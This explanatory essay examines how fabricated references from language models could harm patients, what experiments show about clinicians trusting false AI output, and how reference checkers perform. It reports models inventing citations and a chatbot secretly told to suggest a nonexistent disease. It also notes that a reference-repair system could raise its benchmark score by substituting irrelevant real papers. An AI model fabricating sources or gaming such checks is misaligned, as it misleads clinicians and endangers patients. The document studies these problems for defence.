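This example and its numbers are invented. A group of hospitals treats 2,000 patients a year on one pathway, and 2% of them have major bleeding. The hospitals switch from drug A to drug B because of a reference to a trial that never happened. Drug B is worse, and the rate of major bleeding rises to 3%. For comparison, a doctor elsewhere makes the same switch for one patient on a chatbot's advice.

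| | Pathway, in one year | Single consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Patients exposed | 2,000 | 1 |
| Expected events on drug A | 40 | 0.02 |
| Expected events on drug B | 60 | 0.03 |
| Extra events | 20 | 0.01 |

Each patient faces the same added risk of one in 100. The pathway does 2,000 times as much harm in a year because it applies the mistake to everyone. Separate consultations could do as much harm in total if a popular chatbot gave thousands of doctors the same wrong answer. That might be harder to put right because there would be no shared document to correct, whereas the hospitals can withdraw the pathway.

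The total also grows each month until someone notices. If the hospitals find the mistake after six months, there will have been about ten extra bleeds. Correction can be slow. Of the retracted trials that Xu and colleagues studied, half stayed in print for more than 21 months and a quarter for more than seven years. At 20 extra bleeds a year, there would be about 35 in 21 months and 140 in seven years. An invented trial might not last as long, because it is easier to expose than a flawed real one, but someone has to look for it first.

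The harm may not be noticeable in patients' results at any one hospital. Suppose ten hospitals each have 200 patients, and each expects four major bleeds a year on drug A and six on drug B. A hospital that stayed on drug A would still have six or more in about one year out of five by chance, so no single hospital would have much reason to worry. A rise from 40 to 60 across all ten would be very hard to attribute to chance, but someone would have to add the figures together to see it.

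Severity also depends on whether the injury can be undone. The hospitals could stop 20 extra cases of nausea by switching back to drug A, but if some of the 20 bleeds are in the brain, switching back would not help those patients. When a pathway's mistakes could cause permanent harm, hospitals should check its references before it starts, even if its authors are confident and the expected number of events is small.

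A false reference can harm patients by keeping them from a treatment that could help. For example, a teenage boy about to start chemotherapy that may leave him infertile could freeze sperm beforehand so that he can have children later. But his hospital's pathway might drop the referral, citing an invented study as evidence that fertility nearly always recovers after this chemotherapy. His cancer treatment would go as planned, and the hospital would have no adverse event to count. He might discover that he is infertile only ten years later, when he and his partner try to have a child.

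## Do false references change what clinicians do, and have patients been harmed?

In several experiments, doctors accepted false medical material from a language model, and in one, most said they would act on it. None of these experiments tested a fabricated reference on its own, and no one appears to have publicly traced a patient's injury to one. But other kinds of bad evidence have changed treatment on a large scale, for example in opioid prescribing and the use of beta blockers around surgery.

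### Would a doctor act on a false abstract?

The most direct experiment appeared in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in 2026. According to Yesil's (2026) summary, *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts*, the researchers recruited 20 doctors in emergency medicine and trauma surgery at four German hospitals. Each doctor rated four abstracts written by GPT-5 in "Thinking" mode. Half of the abstracts made accurate claims, and the rest made claims the researchers knew to be false, backed by plausible explanations.

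The doctors would have acted on the true abstracts in 31 of 40 ratings (78%) and on the false ones in 23 of 40 (58%). The researchers analysed these decisions like diagnostic test results, where a "positive" result means that the doctor would act. The *likelihood ratio* of a positive result is the rate of positives among true abstracts divided by the rate among false ones, which here is 0.775 / 0.575, or 1.35.

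A reader can use this number to update the odds that a claim is true. If half of the abstracts a doctor sees are true, the odds start at 1 to 1. When she would act on an abstract, the odds that it is true rise to 1.35 to 1, a probability of 57%. When she would not, the ratio is 0.225 / 0.425, or 0.53, and the probability falls to 35%. The table repeats the calculation for doctors who see fewer false abstracts.

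| True among all abstracts | True among those she would act on | True among those she would not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57% | 35% |
| 80% | 84% | 68% |
| 95% | 96% | 91% |

The last row is probably closest to ordinary reading. If one abstract in 20 is false, a doctor who acted on every abstract would act on a false claim 5% of the time. Using her judgement would reduce that to just under 4%, but she would also reject more than a fifth of the sound abstracts.

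With so few ratings, the true ratio could be quite different. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.98 to 1.85. At a ratio of 1, a doctor's decision would give no information about whether the claim is true, and even a ratio of 1.85 would only raise a probability of 50% to 65%. The interval may be too narrow, because each doctor contributed four ratings and a trusting doctor is likely to trust more than one abstract.

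The doctors rated true and false abstracts almost equally for accuracy (3.15 and 2.88) and structure (3.23 and 3.20), which suggests they had little basis for telling them apart. Yesil draws a stronger conclusion, that polished writing tricks doctors into trusting false claims. The experiment can't show that, because it had no badly written false abstracts for comparison. The doctors gave higher marks for accuracy, precision and structure to the abstracts they would act on, but someone who already believes an abstract will naturally call it accurate. Their marks for grammar made no difference to whether they would act on an abstract.

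Spotting AI writing would not have helped them, since GPT-5 wrote the true abstracts too. Doctors also don't seem to be good at it. In *Confidence without consensus?*, eight urologists read 60 abstracts, four versions of each of 15 studies, and judged whether a person or an AI had written each one. They recognised the AI-written abstracts 49.3% of the time.

The German doctors also only said what they would do. With a real patient, a doctor might look the claim up or ask a colleague, or might be too busy to do either. An abstract is also more persuasive than a bare reference because it includes results and an explanation. A chatbot's answer falls somewhere in between, with an explanation in the text and a reference attached. The experiment had no group of doctors who saw the same false claim without the reference, so it could not measure what the reference adds.

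### Wrong suggestions and an invented disease

A randomised trial provides better evidence that false output changes how doctors reason. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI and then worked through six fictitious cases, for which they could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers gave one group error-free suggestions and inserted clinically significant mistakes into the other group's suggestions. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, and the group with the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

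Since the researchers assigned the groups at random, the mistakes very probably caused the difference, and the course evidently didn't fully protect the physicians from them. Both groups had a chatbot, so the trial shows that doctors do worse with wrong suggestions than with right ones. It doesn't show whether a doctor with a flawed chatbot does worse than a doctor with none.

Le Guellec and colleagues at Lille University Hospital in France tested something closer to a fabricated reference. They invented a disease, "neurocadmiumatosis", and secretly instructed a chatbot to suggest it as the most likely diagnosis. Of 41 doctors who interpreted brain scans with the chatbot's help, 18 listed the invented disease as a possible diagnosis, according to 山下 (2026) in *AIが生成した“存在しない病名”、研修医の44％が信用 見抜けた医師との差は？* ("44% of trainee doctors trusted an AI-generated 'nonexistent disease': how did those who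 saw through it differ?").

Fifteen of the 18 doctors who accepted the invented disease still ranked the correct diagnosis first and put the invented one second or third. Their median confidence in the invented diagnosis was 37%, compared with 80% for their first choice. The chatbot improved the doctors' overall accuracy from 52% to 61%, and those who accepted the invented disease gained as much as those who rejected it. A wrong second choice can still lead to an unnecessary test.

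Of the 26 doctors with six months or less of training in neuroradiology, 18 accepted the disease, while none of the 15 with more training did. Experience may not protect doctors as well against fabricated references. Specialists expect to know the names of the diseases in their field, so an unfamiliar name is a warning, but they don't expect to know every recent paper.

### Do references make an answer more convincing?

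Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* explains that references are supposed to let doctors and patients verify what a model tells them. This only works if somebody opens them. If people treat the presence of a reference as a sign of quality, a fabricated one could make a false answer more convincing.

There is good experimental evidence that adding links and citations to AI search results makes the general public trust the results more, even when the links and citations are wrong or hallucinated. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found this in a randomised experiment with a sample representative of the US population.

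Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*. They showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some of which were random. People trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have exposed the bad citations, but people who already doubted an answer may also have been more likely to check, so their lower trust is harder to interpret than the rise from adding citations.

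Few people seem to check the sources of AI answers during ordinary browsing. Pew Research Center tracked the web use of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that when a Google results page included an AI summary, they clicked a link in the summary on about 1% of visits. Most of those searches probably had little at stake. A doctor choosing a dose has much more reason to open the source, so the 1% figure is a poor guide to how often doctors check.

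People don't need references to trust a medical answer. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 participants rated medical answers from doctors and from a language model, and could not reliably tell them apart. They rated the model's answers that physicians had labelled inaccurate very similarly to the doctors' answers. If people already trust fluent text that much, a reference may not add much, at least for patients.

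Doctors have a professional reason to be more careful. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license doctors in the United States, adopted a policy in April 2024 that holds doctors accountable for harm from their use of AI. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, questions whether holding them accountable is still realistic, given how often they miss errors in AI output. This concern is weaker for references than for a model's reasoning, because a doctor can search for a title but may be unable to reconstruct why the model preferred one drug.

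Neither experiment on citations measured doctors' treatment decisions. A reference plausibly makes a doctor somewhat more willing to act on a false answer, because doctors learn to value published evidence. But they also learn to question it, so the effect could be smaller or larger than it is among the public.

### What clinicians report

*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) is often cited for the claim that clinicians already meet this problem at work. In its survey, 91.8% of 70 clinicians had encountered medical hallucinations and 84.7% thought these could harm patients. The term covers any misleading medical content from a model, so fabricated references are only a small part of the subject.

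The percentages do not fit the sample size of 70. No whole number of people out of 70 gives 91.8%, but 56 out of 61 does, and 61 people answered a related question about how often AI output is correct. The 84.7% matches 50 out of 59. In an earlier version of the paper, 59 people rated the impact of the hallucinations they had encountered on a scale from 1 to 5, and 50 chose a rating above "no impact".

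If the second figure comes from that question, it sounds more alarming than it should. Of the 50 people, 22 rated the impact as low, 21 as moderate, and only seven as high or very high.

"Clinicians" is also a loose description of the 75 participants, of whom 23 were physicians, 29 were medical researchers or scientists, 15 were data scientists or analysts, and most of the rest were biomedical engineers. The survey ran online from September to December 2024, and 40 of the participants used AI tools every day. People who use these tools heavily, or who have had a bad experience with one, are more likely to answer a survey about AI errors. We therefore can't use the result to estimate what share of all clinicians have encountered hallucinations.

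The survey's respondents encountered hallucinations most often in literature reviews, with 38 mentions, compared with 15 for diagnosing patients and 13 for treatment recommendations. Citations got only one mention, although one would expect to find false citations in literature reviews. About 85% said they checked other sources to deal with hallucinations, while 11 people said they ignored the erroneous output.

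Respondents to a survey like this can report only the hallucinations they noticed. The survey therefore misses the cases that matter most for patients, those in which a doctor believed the false answer. A larger sample would not fix this.

### Has anyone been hurt?

Investigators and journalists have found fabricated references in journal articles, a thesis, a grant application and government reports, but none of these cases is known to have harmed a patient. The best-known injury after a chatbot's advice involved no reported reference. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* describes a man who wanted a substitute for table salt (sodium chloride). After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced it with sodium bromide and developed bromism, a form of poisoning that can cause paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors wrote that a medical expert would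 be very unlikely to mention sodium bromide to someone looking for a salt substitute.

The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked it a similar question, it mentioned bromide, but they couldn't establish what it had told him. They would have had no way to know if ChatGPT had cited an invented study on the safety of bromide.

Harm from AI-generated health advice usually stays hidden. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, gives three reasons: the only record of the advice is on the company's platform, users have no channel for reporting harm, and independent researchers cannot measure the consequences.

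Harm from a fabricated reference would be even harder to trace than harm from bad advice. Suppose a doctor prescribes drug B to one patient because a chatbot cited an invented trial, and the patient has a major bleed. Every blood thinner carries that risk, so nobody has a reason to investigate. Even if someone did, the medical record would show the drug, the dose and perhaps the diagnosis, but seldom the article that persuaded the doctor. She may have closed the chat months ago. Even if she remembers it, she would have to admit that she acted on a source she never opened, while her licensing board holds her responsible for the result. An investigator would also have to show that she would have chosen drug A without the citation.

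The effects of a fabricated reference are much easier to trace in a guideline, because its recommendations and references are public. An investigator could look for a fabricated reference, work out whether a recommendation depends on it, and compare patients' outcomes before and after hospitals adopted the advice. Topaz, whose team is finding fabricated references in guidelines, has not publicly named a recommendation that depends on one.

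The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that patients are safe. It is slightly more reassuring for guidelines than for private consultations, where harm could be fairly common without anyone noticing. But the history of misused evidence suggests that even widespread public mistakes can take many years to discover.

### The letter about opioid addiction

In January 1980, *The New England Journal of Medicine* published a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick. They had examined the files of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one opioid. They found only four reasonably well documented cases of addiction among those with no history of it. They did not study people who took opioids at home for months to treat chronic pain.

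Other authors cited the 1980 letter for more than it had shown. *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) found 608 articles that cited it. Of these, 439 (72.2%) cited it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (80.8%) did not mention that the patients had been in hospital. Other letters published in the journal around the same time had a median of 11 citations.

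Citations of the letter rose considerably after the painkiller OxyContin came on the market in the mid-1990s. Leung and colleagues believe the letter contributed to the North American opioid crisis by easing doctors' fears about addiction during long-term treatment. This is plausible, but we can't tell from citation counts how many prescriptions the letter influenced, and doctors were hearing the same message from salespeople. In 2007, OxyContin's manufacturer and three of its executives pleaded guilty to charges of misleading doctors and others about the risk of addiction.

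Unlike a fabricated reference, the letter exists and, as far as anyone knows, its numbers are accurate. The fault lay with authors who cited it for claims it did not support. Any of them, or their editors and reviewers, could have discovered the problem by reading the letter's five sentences. An invented paper has no text to check a claim against, but a search would show that it does not exist.

Many authors evidently either did not read the letter or ignored what it was about. An invented paper could spread in the same way, as the Van der Geer entry did.

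### The beta-blocker trials

Beta blockers slow the heart and reduce its need for oxygen, so doctors hoped that starting them before an operation would prevent heart attacks during and after it. The most impressive evidence came from DECREASE, a series of studies led from Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. In the first, published in 1999, 112 high-risk patients had surgery on major blood vessels. Of those who took the beta blocker bisoprolol, 3.4% died of heart problems or had a heart attack, compared with 34% of the others.

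Don Poldermans, who led the DECREASE research, also chaired the committee behind the 2009 European guideline, which recommended beta blockers for several groups of surgical patients. In 2011 Erasmus dismissed him for breaches of research integrity, which he said were unintentional. Hospital investigators later found serious faults in several of the studies.

Bouri, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2014) then recalculated the effects of beta blockers without DECREASE in *Meta-analysis of secure randomised controlled trials of β-blockade to prevent perioperative death in non-cardiac surgery*. In the remaining nine trials, with 10,529 patients, starting a beta blocker before surgery reduced non-fatal heart attacks by 27% but increased strokes by 73% and deaths within 30 days by 27%.

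Unlike an invented trial, the DECREASE studies had full articles, so even a careful reviewer could include them in a pooled analysis. Discovering the problem took an investigation with access to the hospital's records. One of the studies' investigators also sat on the guideline committee and could argue for them there.

The number of deaths caused by the guideline is still in dispute. In early 2014 Cole and Francis, who helped write the new analysis, estimated in the *European Heart Journal* that the guideline might have caused up to 800,000 deaths in Europe over five years. The journal took the article down soon after posting it.

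The estimate assumes the 27% increase applies to everyone the guideline covered, which there are good reasons to doubt. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 1% to 60%. At 27%, the drug would account for about 21% of the deaths among treated patients (0.27 / 1.27), but that share could be as low as 1% or as high as 38% within the interval. Nearly 80% of the patients studied were in one trial, POISE, which started a high dose only hours before surgery. The guideline advised starting a low dose at least a week ahead and adjusting it, which may well be safer. Not every doctor followed the guideline, either.

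These objections undermine the figure of 800,000 more than the case for changing the guideline. POISE was published in 2008, so the committee already had evidence of extra deaths when it recommended the drugs. The European and American guidelines did not drop DECREASE from their evidence or weaken their advice on starting beta blockers until August 2014, almost three years after Erasmus dismissed Poldermans.

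## Which checks catch fabricated references, and what do they miss?

Anyone can usually expose a fabricated reference with one title search, which is far easier than discrediting the DECREASE trials was. But a title search can't show whether a real article supports the claim it's cited for. Software that checks thousands of published papers this way also raises far more false alarms than correct ones.

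### Checking one reference

A complete check has five steps:

1. Split the reference into authors, title, journal, year, pages and identifier.
2. Look up the identifier and see whether it leads to a publication.
3. Compare that publication's title and full author list with the reference. If they agree, go to step 5.
4. Otherwise, search for the title in several indexes, such as PubMed, Crossref and Google Scholar. If the work turns up, correct the reference from its record. If no index has it, look at the journal's own contents for that issue. If the article isn't there either, treat the reference as fabricated.
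5. Open the source and read whether it supports the claim.

| Step | Fabricated | Corrupted | Misattributed | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split into parts | Only crude ones, such as a future year | No | No | No |
| Look up the identifier | Only if it leads nowhere | No | No | No |
| Compare title and authors | Raises suspicion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Search for the title | Yes | Yes | Finds the right identifier | No |
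| Read the source | Yes, as there is nothing to read | No | No | Yes |

The hormone article that ChatGPT-4 invented for Safrai and Orwig has a working DOI, so it would pass a check that only tested whether the DOI works. Comparing the cited title with the title at that DOI reveals a mismatch, but a real paper cited with the wrong DOI would show one too, so the checker still has to search for the cited title to find out whether the article exists.

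A check should compare the whole author list, because models often get the first author right and invent the others. Scholar Sidekick, an online checker that Tay tried, mainly compares the title, first author, year and journal, so it could miss this error.

A search that fails for technical reasons, such as a database timing out or refusing the request, leaves the reference unchecked. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* follows this rule in its second version, after the first made much worse mistakes.

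### What goes wrong when software does it

That first version reported that 17.0% of the references in 50 AI survey papers led to no real publication. The corrected figure is 0.14%. The original software read the references from PDF files, but it lost spaces between words and often treated the text after a DOI as part of the DOI, which broke valid DOIs. Of the 939 references it counted as "phantom", 731 could be traced to an entry in the papers' source files, and none of those 731 was fabricated.

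The re-audit also shows how a fabrication can pass a check. Nine of its 13 fabricated references combine parts of real publications. One has the correct arXiv number for a real paper on a method called Self-Refine, but "with GPT-4" has been added to the title and the authors are invented. A reader who looks up the number will find the real paper and may well take that as confirmation of the reference.

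The first automated pass flagged only five of the 13 fabricated references as likely fabrications. It classed the other eight as partial matches because their titles resembled those of real works. A later comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine combined references, and the auditor found the other seven by reading the entries.

### Why most flags are false

The checking method that caught 96.8% of the problematic cardiology references also wrongly flagged 1.4% of the sound ones. How far to trust its flags depends on how many references are bad to begin with. If *p* is the share of bad references, *s* the share of those that the checker catches, and *f* the share of sound references that it wrongly flags, then:

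share of flags that are right = *s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

The table applies this to 10,000 references from three sources.

| Source of the references | Bad | Caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology reviews by GPT-5.5 (11.5% bad) | 1,150 | 1,113 | 124 | 90% |
| Recent biomedical papers (0.27% fabricated) | 27 | 26 | 140 | 16% |
| AI survey papers (0.14% fabricated) | 14 | 14 | 140 | 9% |

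The checker is equally accurate in all three rows, but published papers contain so many sound references that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than there are fabrications. The 16% is also uncertain, because the cardiology test included only 208 sound references. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as low as 0.3%, which would make 47% of the flags right, or as high as 4%, which would make 6% right. Published papers also contain misattributed references, so some flags on references that aren't fabricated would point to other real errors.

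An editor therefore can't reject a paper just because software flagged a reference. Suppose a publisher screens 1,000 biomedical papers with 50 references each. The checker would find about 131 of the 135 fabricated references and wrongly flag about 700 real ones. Checking the flags, at ten minutes each, would take a person about 138 hours. Looking up all 50,000 references by hand, at a minute each, would take more than 800 hours, so the software still saves most of that time.

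*GhostCite* describes software that checked 2.2 million references and flagged 2,530. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month reviewing the flagged references and found that 51.4% were valid, 19.4% were websites and other non-academic sources, and only 29.2% were invalid. Most of the flags were therefore wrong, even though the software had wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000 of the references it checked.

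The researchers also examined 400 references that the software had passed and found no invalid ones. But a sample of 400 can't rule out an error rate of about 0.7%, which would mean some 16,000 missed references, compared with the 739 invalid ones they had confirmed.

Reviewers can save time by starting with papers that have several flags. Sakai and colleagues confirmed a hallucinated reference in 5% of the papers with one flag, 41% of those with three, and 77% of those with four or more. A reviewer who read only the 168 of the 2,950 papers with at least three flags would have found 96 of the 295 affected papers. The other two thirds of the affected papers had only one or two flags, so a reviewer using this shortcut would find the carelessly written papers but miss most of those with a single false reference.

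### How automated checkers compare

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of automated checkers. The researchers assembled 2,526 references, of which 1,036 are correct and 1,490 have one of 14 kinds of fault. The faults range from obvious ones, such as authors called John Doe and Jane Smith, to subtle ones, such as citing the AI paper "Attention Is All You Need" as "Attention Is All You Want". The researchers made most of the faulty entries themselves, and 108 came from real papers.

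The table shows results for the 1,119 references in the main comparison. The last two columns give the share of flags that would be right at two rates of bad references. Kim and colleagues consider 2% realistic for a conference, and 0.27% is the estimate for recent biomedical papers.

| Checker | Faulty ones caught | Sound ones flagged | Right flags at 2% | Right flags at 0.27% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
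| DOI lookup only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9.4% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16.3% | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 10.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| bibtex-updater | 82.0% | 5.1% | 24.8% | 4.2% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% | 6.8% |

The three models without database searches judged each reference from memory. Models caught more faults when they could search, but searching could also make them wrongly flag many more sound references. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 12.7% of them without a search tool and 43.1% with one. The models tended to flag a reference when a single database had no record of it, although every database lacks many real papers.

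Kim and colleagues tested this explanation by applying different rules to the same searches of three databases. Flagging a reference if any database lacked the title caught 83.5% of the faulty references but also flagged 72.9% of the sound ones. Flagging it only if all three lacked the title reduced the share of sound references flagged to 4.9%, but caught only 25.1% of the faulty ones, because many of them give a real title with the wrong authors or venue. A good checker should therefore call a work missing only when several indexes lack the title, and compare the other details whenever it finds a matching title.

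Bibtex-updater, which one of the researchers wrote, works this way and does not use a language model. In the last row of the table, it settles the clear cases itself and passes the uncertain ones, about a fifth of the total, to a model that can search. The researchers developed the tool alongside the test, so they treat its scores as an upper bound. Even at those scores, in ordinary biomedical papers only about one flag in 15 would be correct.

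GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose from 41.1% for papers published between 2021 and 2023 to 75.9% for papers from 2024 and 2025, most likely because it mistook unfamiliar titles for invented ones. Claude Opus 4.7's rate was about 7% in both periods. Guideline panels especially need to find new trials, so a checker that often flags real recent papers as fabricated would be a poor choice for them.

Checkers that use a commercial model can also change without notice. Kim and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 in May and again in September 2026 with the same prompt and references, and its false-alarm rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4%. A journal that tests such a checker once can't assume the result still holds a few months later.

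The ranking also depends on how a hallucinated reference is defined. If flagging a real work with wrong details counts as a false positive, bibtex-updater does better alone than paired with a language model. For a clinician, a wrong year and a trial that never happened are very different problems, so a checker should report which fault it found.

### Clean tests and messy references

*CiteAudit* describes a checker that divides the work among several programs. One extracts the reference's details from the PDF, another looks for the reference among those already verified, and others search the web and scholarly databases. A language model then compares the results with the reference.

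*CiteAudit*, a paper by the developers of a new reference checker, reports that the checker caught 95.1% of the faulty references in a set of 3,356 from real papers, and 74.9% of its flags were right. The commercial checker GPTZero caught 72.4%, and only 19.9% of its flags were right. About 14% of the references in the set were faulty, far more than in ordinary papers. If only 0.27% were faulty, about 5% of the new checker's flags would be right.

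The researchers also used a larger set of references in which they had planted errors. They argue that this set represents real papers well, because GPTZero caught the same share of faulty references in it as in the set from real papers. But this comparison leaves out the sound references. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 sound references in the artificial set, but 48% of those from real papers. Real bibliographies have abbreviations, preprints with changed titles and missing fields, and a checker that has only processed clean entries may wrongly flag all of these as fabricated.

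Studies disagree on how well chatbots check references. *GhostCite* asked 13 models to judge 50 valid and 50 invalid references, and on average they got 38% right, worse than guessing. Baidu's ERNIE rejected all 50 invalid references, but also 44 of the valid ones. These results are hard to reconcile with those for Claude in *HALLMARK* or with the cardiology test. *GhostCite* tested older models, and the researchers acknowledge that their settings may not have fully activated web search. It seems that some models check references well under the right conditions, but that a user who pastes a bibliography into a chatbot and asks "Are these real?" can't tell whether those conditions hold.

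Another check is to ask several models for sources and see which works they agree on. When at least three of Naser's ten models named the same work, it was real 95.6% of the time. This check resembles the test that asks one model repeatedly who wrote a paper. It probably favours famous papers, which most models can recall, and a new or specialised trial would often fail it.

### When software repairs the references

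A checker can also replace the bad references it finds. In *Citation Hallucination Determines Success*, Shi tested this on AI systems that write whole medical papers. The benchmark, MedResearchBench, has three tasks based on data from NHANES, a US health survey. Six systems wrote manuscripts for it, and between 2.9% and 36.8% of their references were hallucinated.

Adding a step that verified and repaired references raised the best system's score for citation integrity from 40.0 to 90.9, and its overall score from 68.9 to 81.8. These are points on the benchmark's own scale, so a score of 90.9 doesn't mean that 90.9% of the references were good.

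A researcher reviewing the preprint on the site PREreview objected that the benchmark checks only whether the new references exist in Crossref or PubMed, not whether they are relevant to the claims. A system could therefore raise its score by replacing each invented reference with any real one. The reviewer also noted that Shi's team chose the benchmark, thresholds and competing systems, and had not registered a plan in advance.

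The objection is serious in medicine. Suppose a manuscript cites an invented trial for the claim that drug B causes no more bleeding than drug A. If the software replaces the false reference with a real paper about drug B that never measured bleeding, the claim is still unsupported, and a title search will no longer expose the problem. It would be safer for the software to delete the false reference and leave the claim visibly unsourced until a person has looked for evidence.

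### When the index itself is wrong

A title search can miss a fabricated reference because Google Scholar builds some records from other papers' reference lists, and some of those records are for works that never existed.

*GhostCite* found one such record for a 2018 article on detecting malicious circuits with thermal maps. A consistent group of researchers cites it, but the volume and page numbers don't fit the journal, and the article isn't in the journal's archives. The *GhostCite* researchers suspect it may have been an internal or restricted paper.

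Even the website that published a paper can supply a wrong reference for it. Sixteen papers in the *GhostCite* audit cite the paper on AugMix, an AI method, under the wrong title, and Google Scholar lists 220 citations to that version. The researchers traced the error to the "cite" button on OpenReview, where the conference published the paper.

Searching more indexes is less useful if they copy from one another. Tay points out that many academic search tools use Semantic Scholar, so a false record there could appear in several of them, and two matching records may come from a single mistake. The article itself is better evidence, or at least its page on the publisher's site and its place in the journal's contents, where the librarian Jessica Waite looked.

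Checks also often flag real references as suspect. The re-audit of AI surveys found 19 real works that none of its indexes listed. *Testing Our Foundations* found that most suspicious references in computing education papers were ordinary errors or acceptable variants, while 30 references in 14 papers were hallucinated. A missing record is a reason to look further, especially for books, reports and articles in small journals.

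### Letting ordinary software print the reference

Fewer references would need checking if language models never wrote them. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (Szeider, 2026) presents a system built for the computer science database DBLP, in which the model only searches the database and chooses a record. The model then passes the record's key to ordinary software, which fetches the reference from DBLP and writes it to a file. The reference never passes through the model, so the model can't alter it.

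Szeider's test included 104 vague descriptions, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". It had three versions: web search alone, direct export from DBLP, and a version in which the model searched DBLP but wrote the entries itself. The figures in the table are averages of three runs.

| Result | Web search | DBLP, model writes | DBLP, software prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reference | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
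| Details missing | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Details wrong | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Nothing found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

With web search alone, the model sometimes replaced an unfamiliar name with a more common one, turning "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" into "Manal Abu Hammad". Access to DBLP stopped these errors, even when the model wrote the entry itself. Having software print the entry made it more complete, because the model often left out DOIs or page numbers. Using software is also safer, because a model that writes the entry could always introduce an error.

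Neither version stopped the model from choosing the wrong paper. This happened in about 15% of cases, and the software then printed an accurate reference to that paper. Some of the descriptions fitted several papers, and clarifying questions weren't possible, so the rate should be lower in normal use. But several trials of the same drug can have nearly identical titles, and an accurate reference to the wrong one will pass every check except reading the paper.

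Academic search tools such as Consensus and Undermind appear to use a similar safeguard. As Tay explains it, the system labels each paper it retrieves, the model cites those labels, and ordinary code rejects any label that doesn't match a retrieved paper. Tay ran 100 references from the two tools through a checker, which flagged seven, but all seven were real. With a sample this small, the true fabrication rate could be as high as 3%, though the design makes that unlikely.

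The code can confirm that the system retrieved a paper, but not that the model described it correctly. A model might cite one paper for another's result, or overstate what the right paper found. Tay mentions tools such as SemanticCite, which compare a claim with the full text of its source, but considers no method foolproof.

### What conferences, journals and authors check

The AI conference ICLR ran an automated reference checker on its 2026 submissions. According to Kim and colleagues, the conference rejected papers with confirmed hallucinations without a full review, and reported a significant number of false positives. Confirmation is important because rejecting papers on the software's flags alone would mostly punish authors whose references are real.

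Tay reports that Springer Nature retracted a machine-learning book because it could not verify 25 of the 46 references. Taylor & Francis returns suspect manuscripts to their authors before publication. This is a sensible response to an uncertain flag, because the authors can usually settle it by supplying the cited article.

Publishers can't rely on authors and reviewers to have checked references already. In the *GhostCite* survey, 72.6% of respondents said they mostly take references from Google Scholar's "Cite" button, and 17.3% of those who use AI tools had cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 76.7% did not check references thoroughly and 80% had never suspected a fake one. Yet 91.5% of all respondents held authors mainly responsible for accurate references.

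The survey had only 94 usable responses, from volunteers recruited largely through computer science conferences and social media, so the percentages may not apply to medical researchers. People also tend to exaggerate their diligence. Although 86.7% of respondents claimed to verify references, many admitted copying entries without checking them. About 70% strongly supported automatic checks at submission. Submission is a good time to check because the authors still have their sources at hand and nobody has yet relied on the paper.

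### How much should a clinical user check?

False alarms are mainly a problem for organisations that screen thousands of papers. Someone with even 40 references can look up each one by hand. The amount of further checking should depend on how many patients the decision affects and whether a mistake could be undone.

A clinician who asks a chatbot which blood thinner to prescribe should search PubMed for the title of the cited trial instead of relying on the link. If the trial exists, the abstract will often show whether it covered the right drug, kind of patient and outcome. If she can't find it, she should treat the chatbot's claim as unsourced and turn to a guideline or a pharmacist. Asking the chatbot whether the reference is real is a poor substitute, as Emsley found. Before a decision that could cause permanent harm, she or a colleague should read the full paper.

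A hospital protocol affects every patient treated under it, so the pharmacist drafting it should start by marking the references that a drug choice, dose or warning depends on. He needs the full text of each one, and a second person should confirm that it supports the protocol's exact wording. They should also look for a retraction notice. He should look up the background references too, since forty references at a minute each take less than an hour. He can then use a reference manager to produce the list from database records. If he uses a chatbot to polish the text afterwards, he should check that it hasn't changed the list.

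A guideline panel has more references and affects far more patients, but it also has more staff. Its reviewers already obtain the full text of the studies in the evidence tables. The panel should also confirm that every other reference exists, including those in the introduction and those an expert suggested in a meeting. Where the panel takes a claim from a review, someone should open the original study. Software can do the first pass through several hundred references, provided that a person examines every flag and the panel doesn't treat a critical reference as checked just because the software didn't flag it. The panel should record which recommendations depend on which references, so that if someone later reports a false reference, it knows which recommendations to reconsider.
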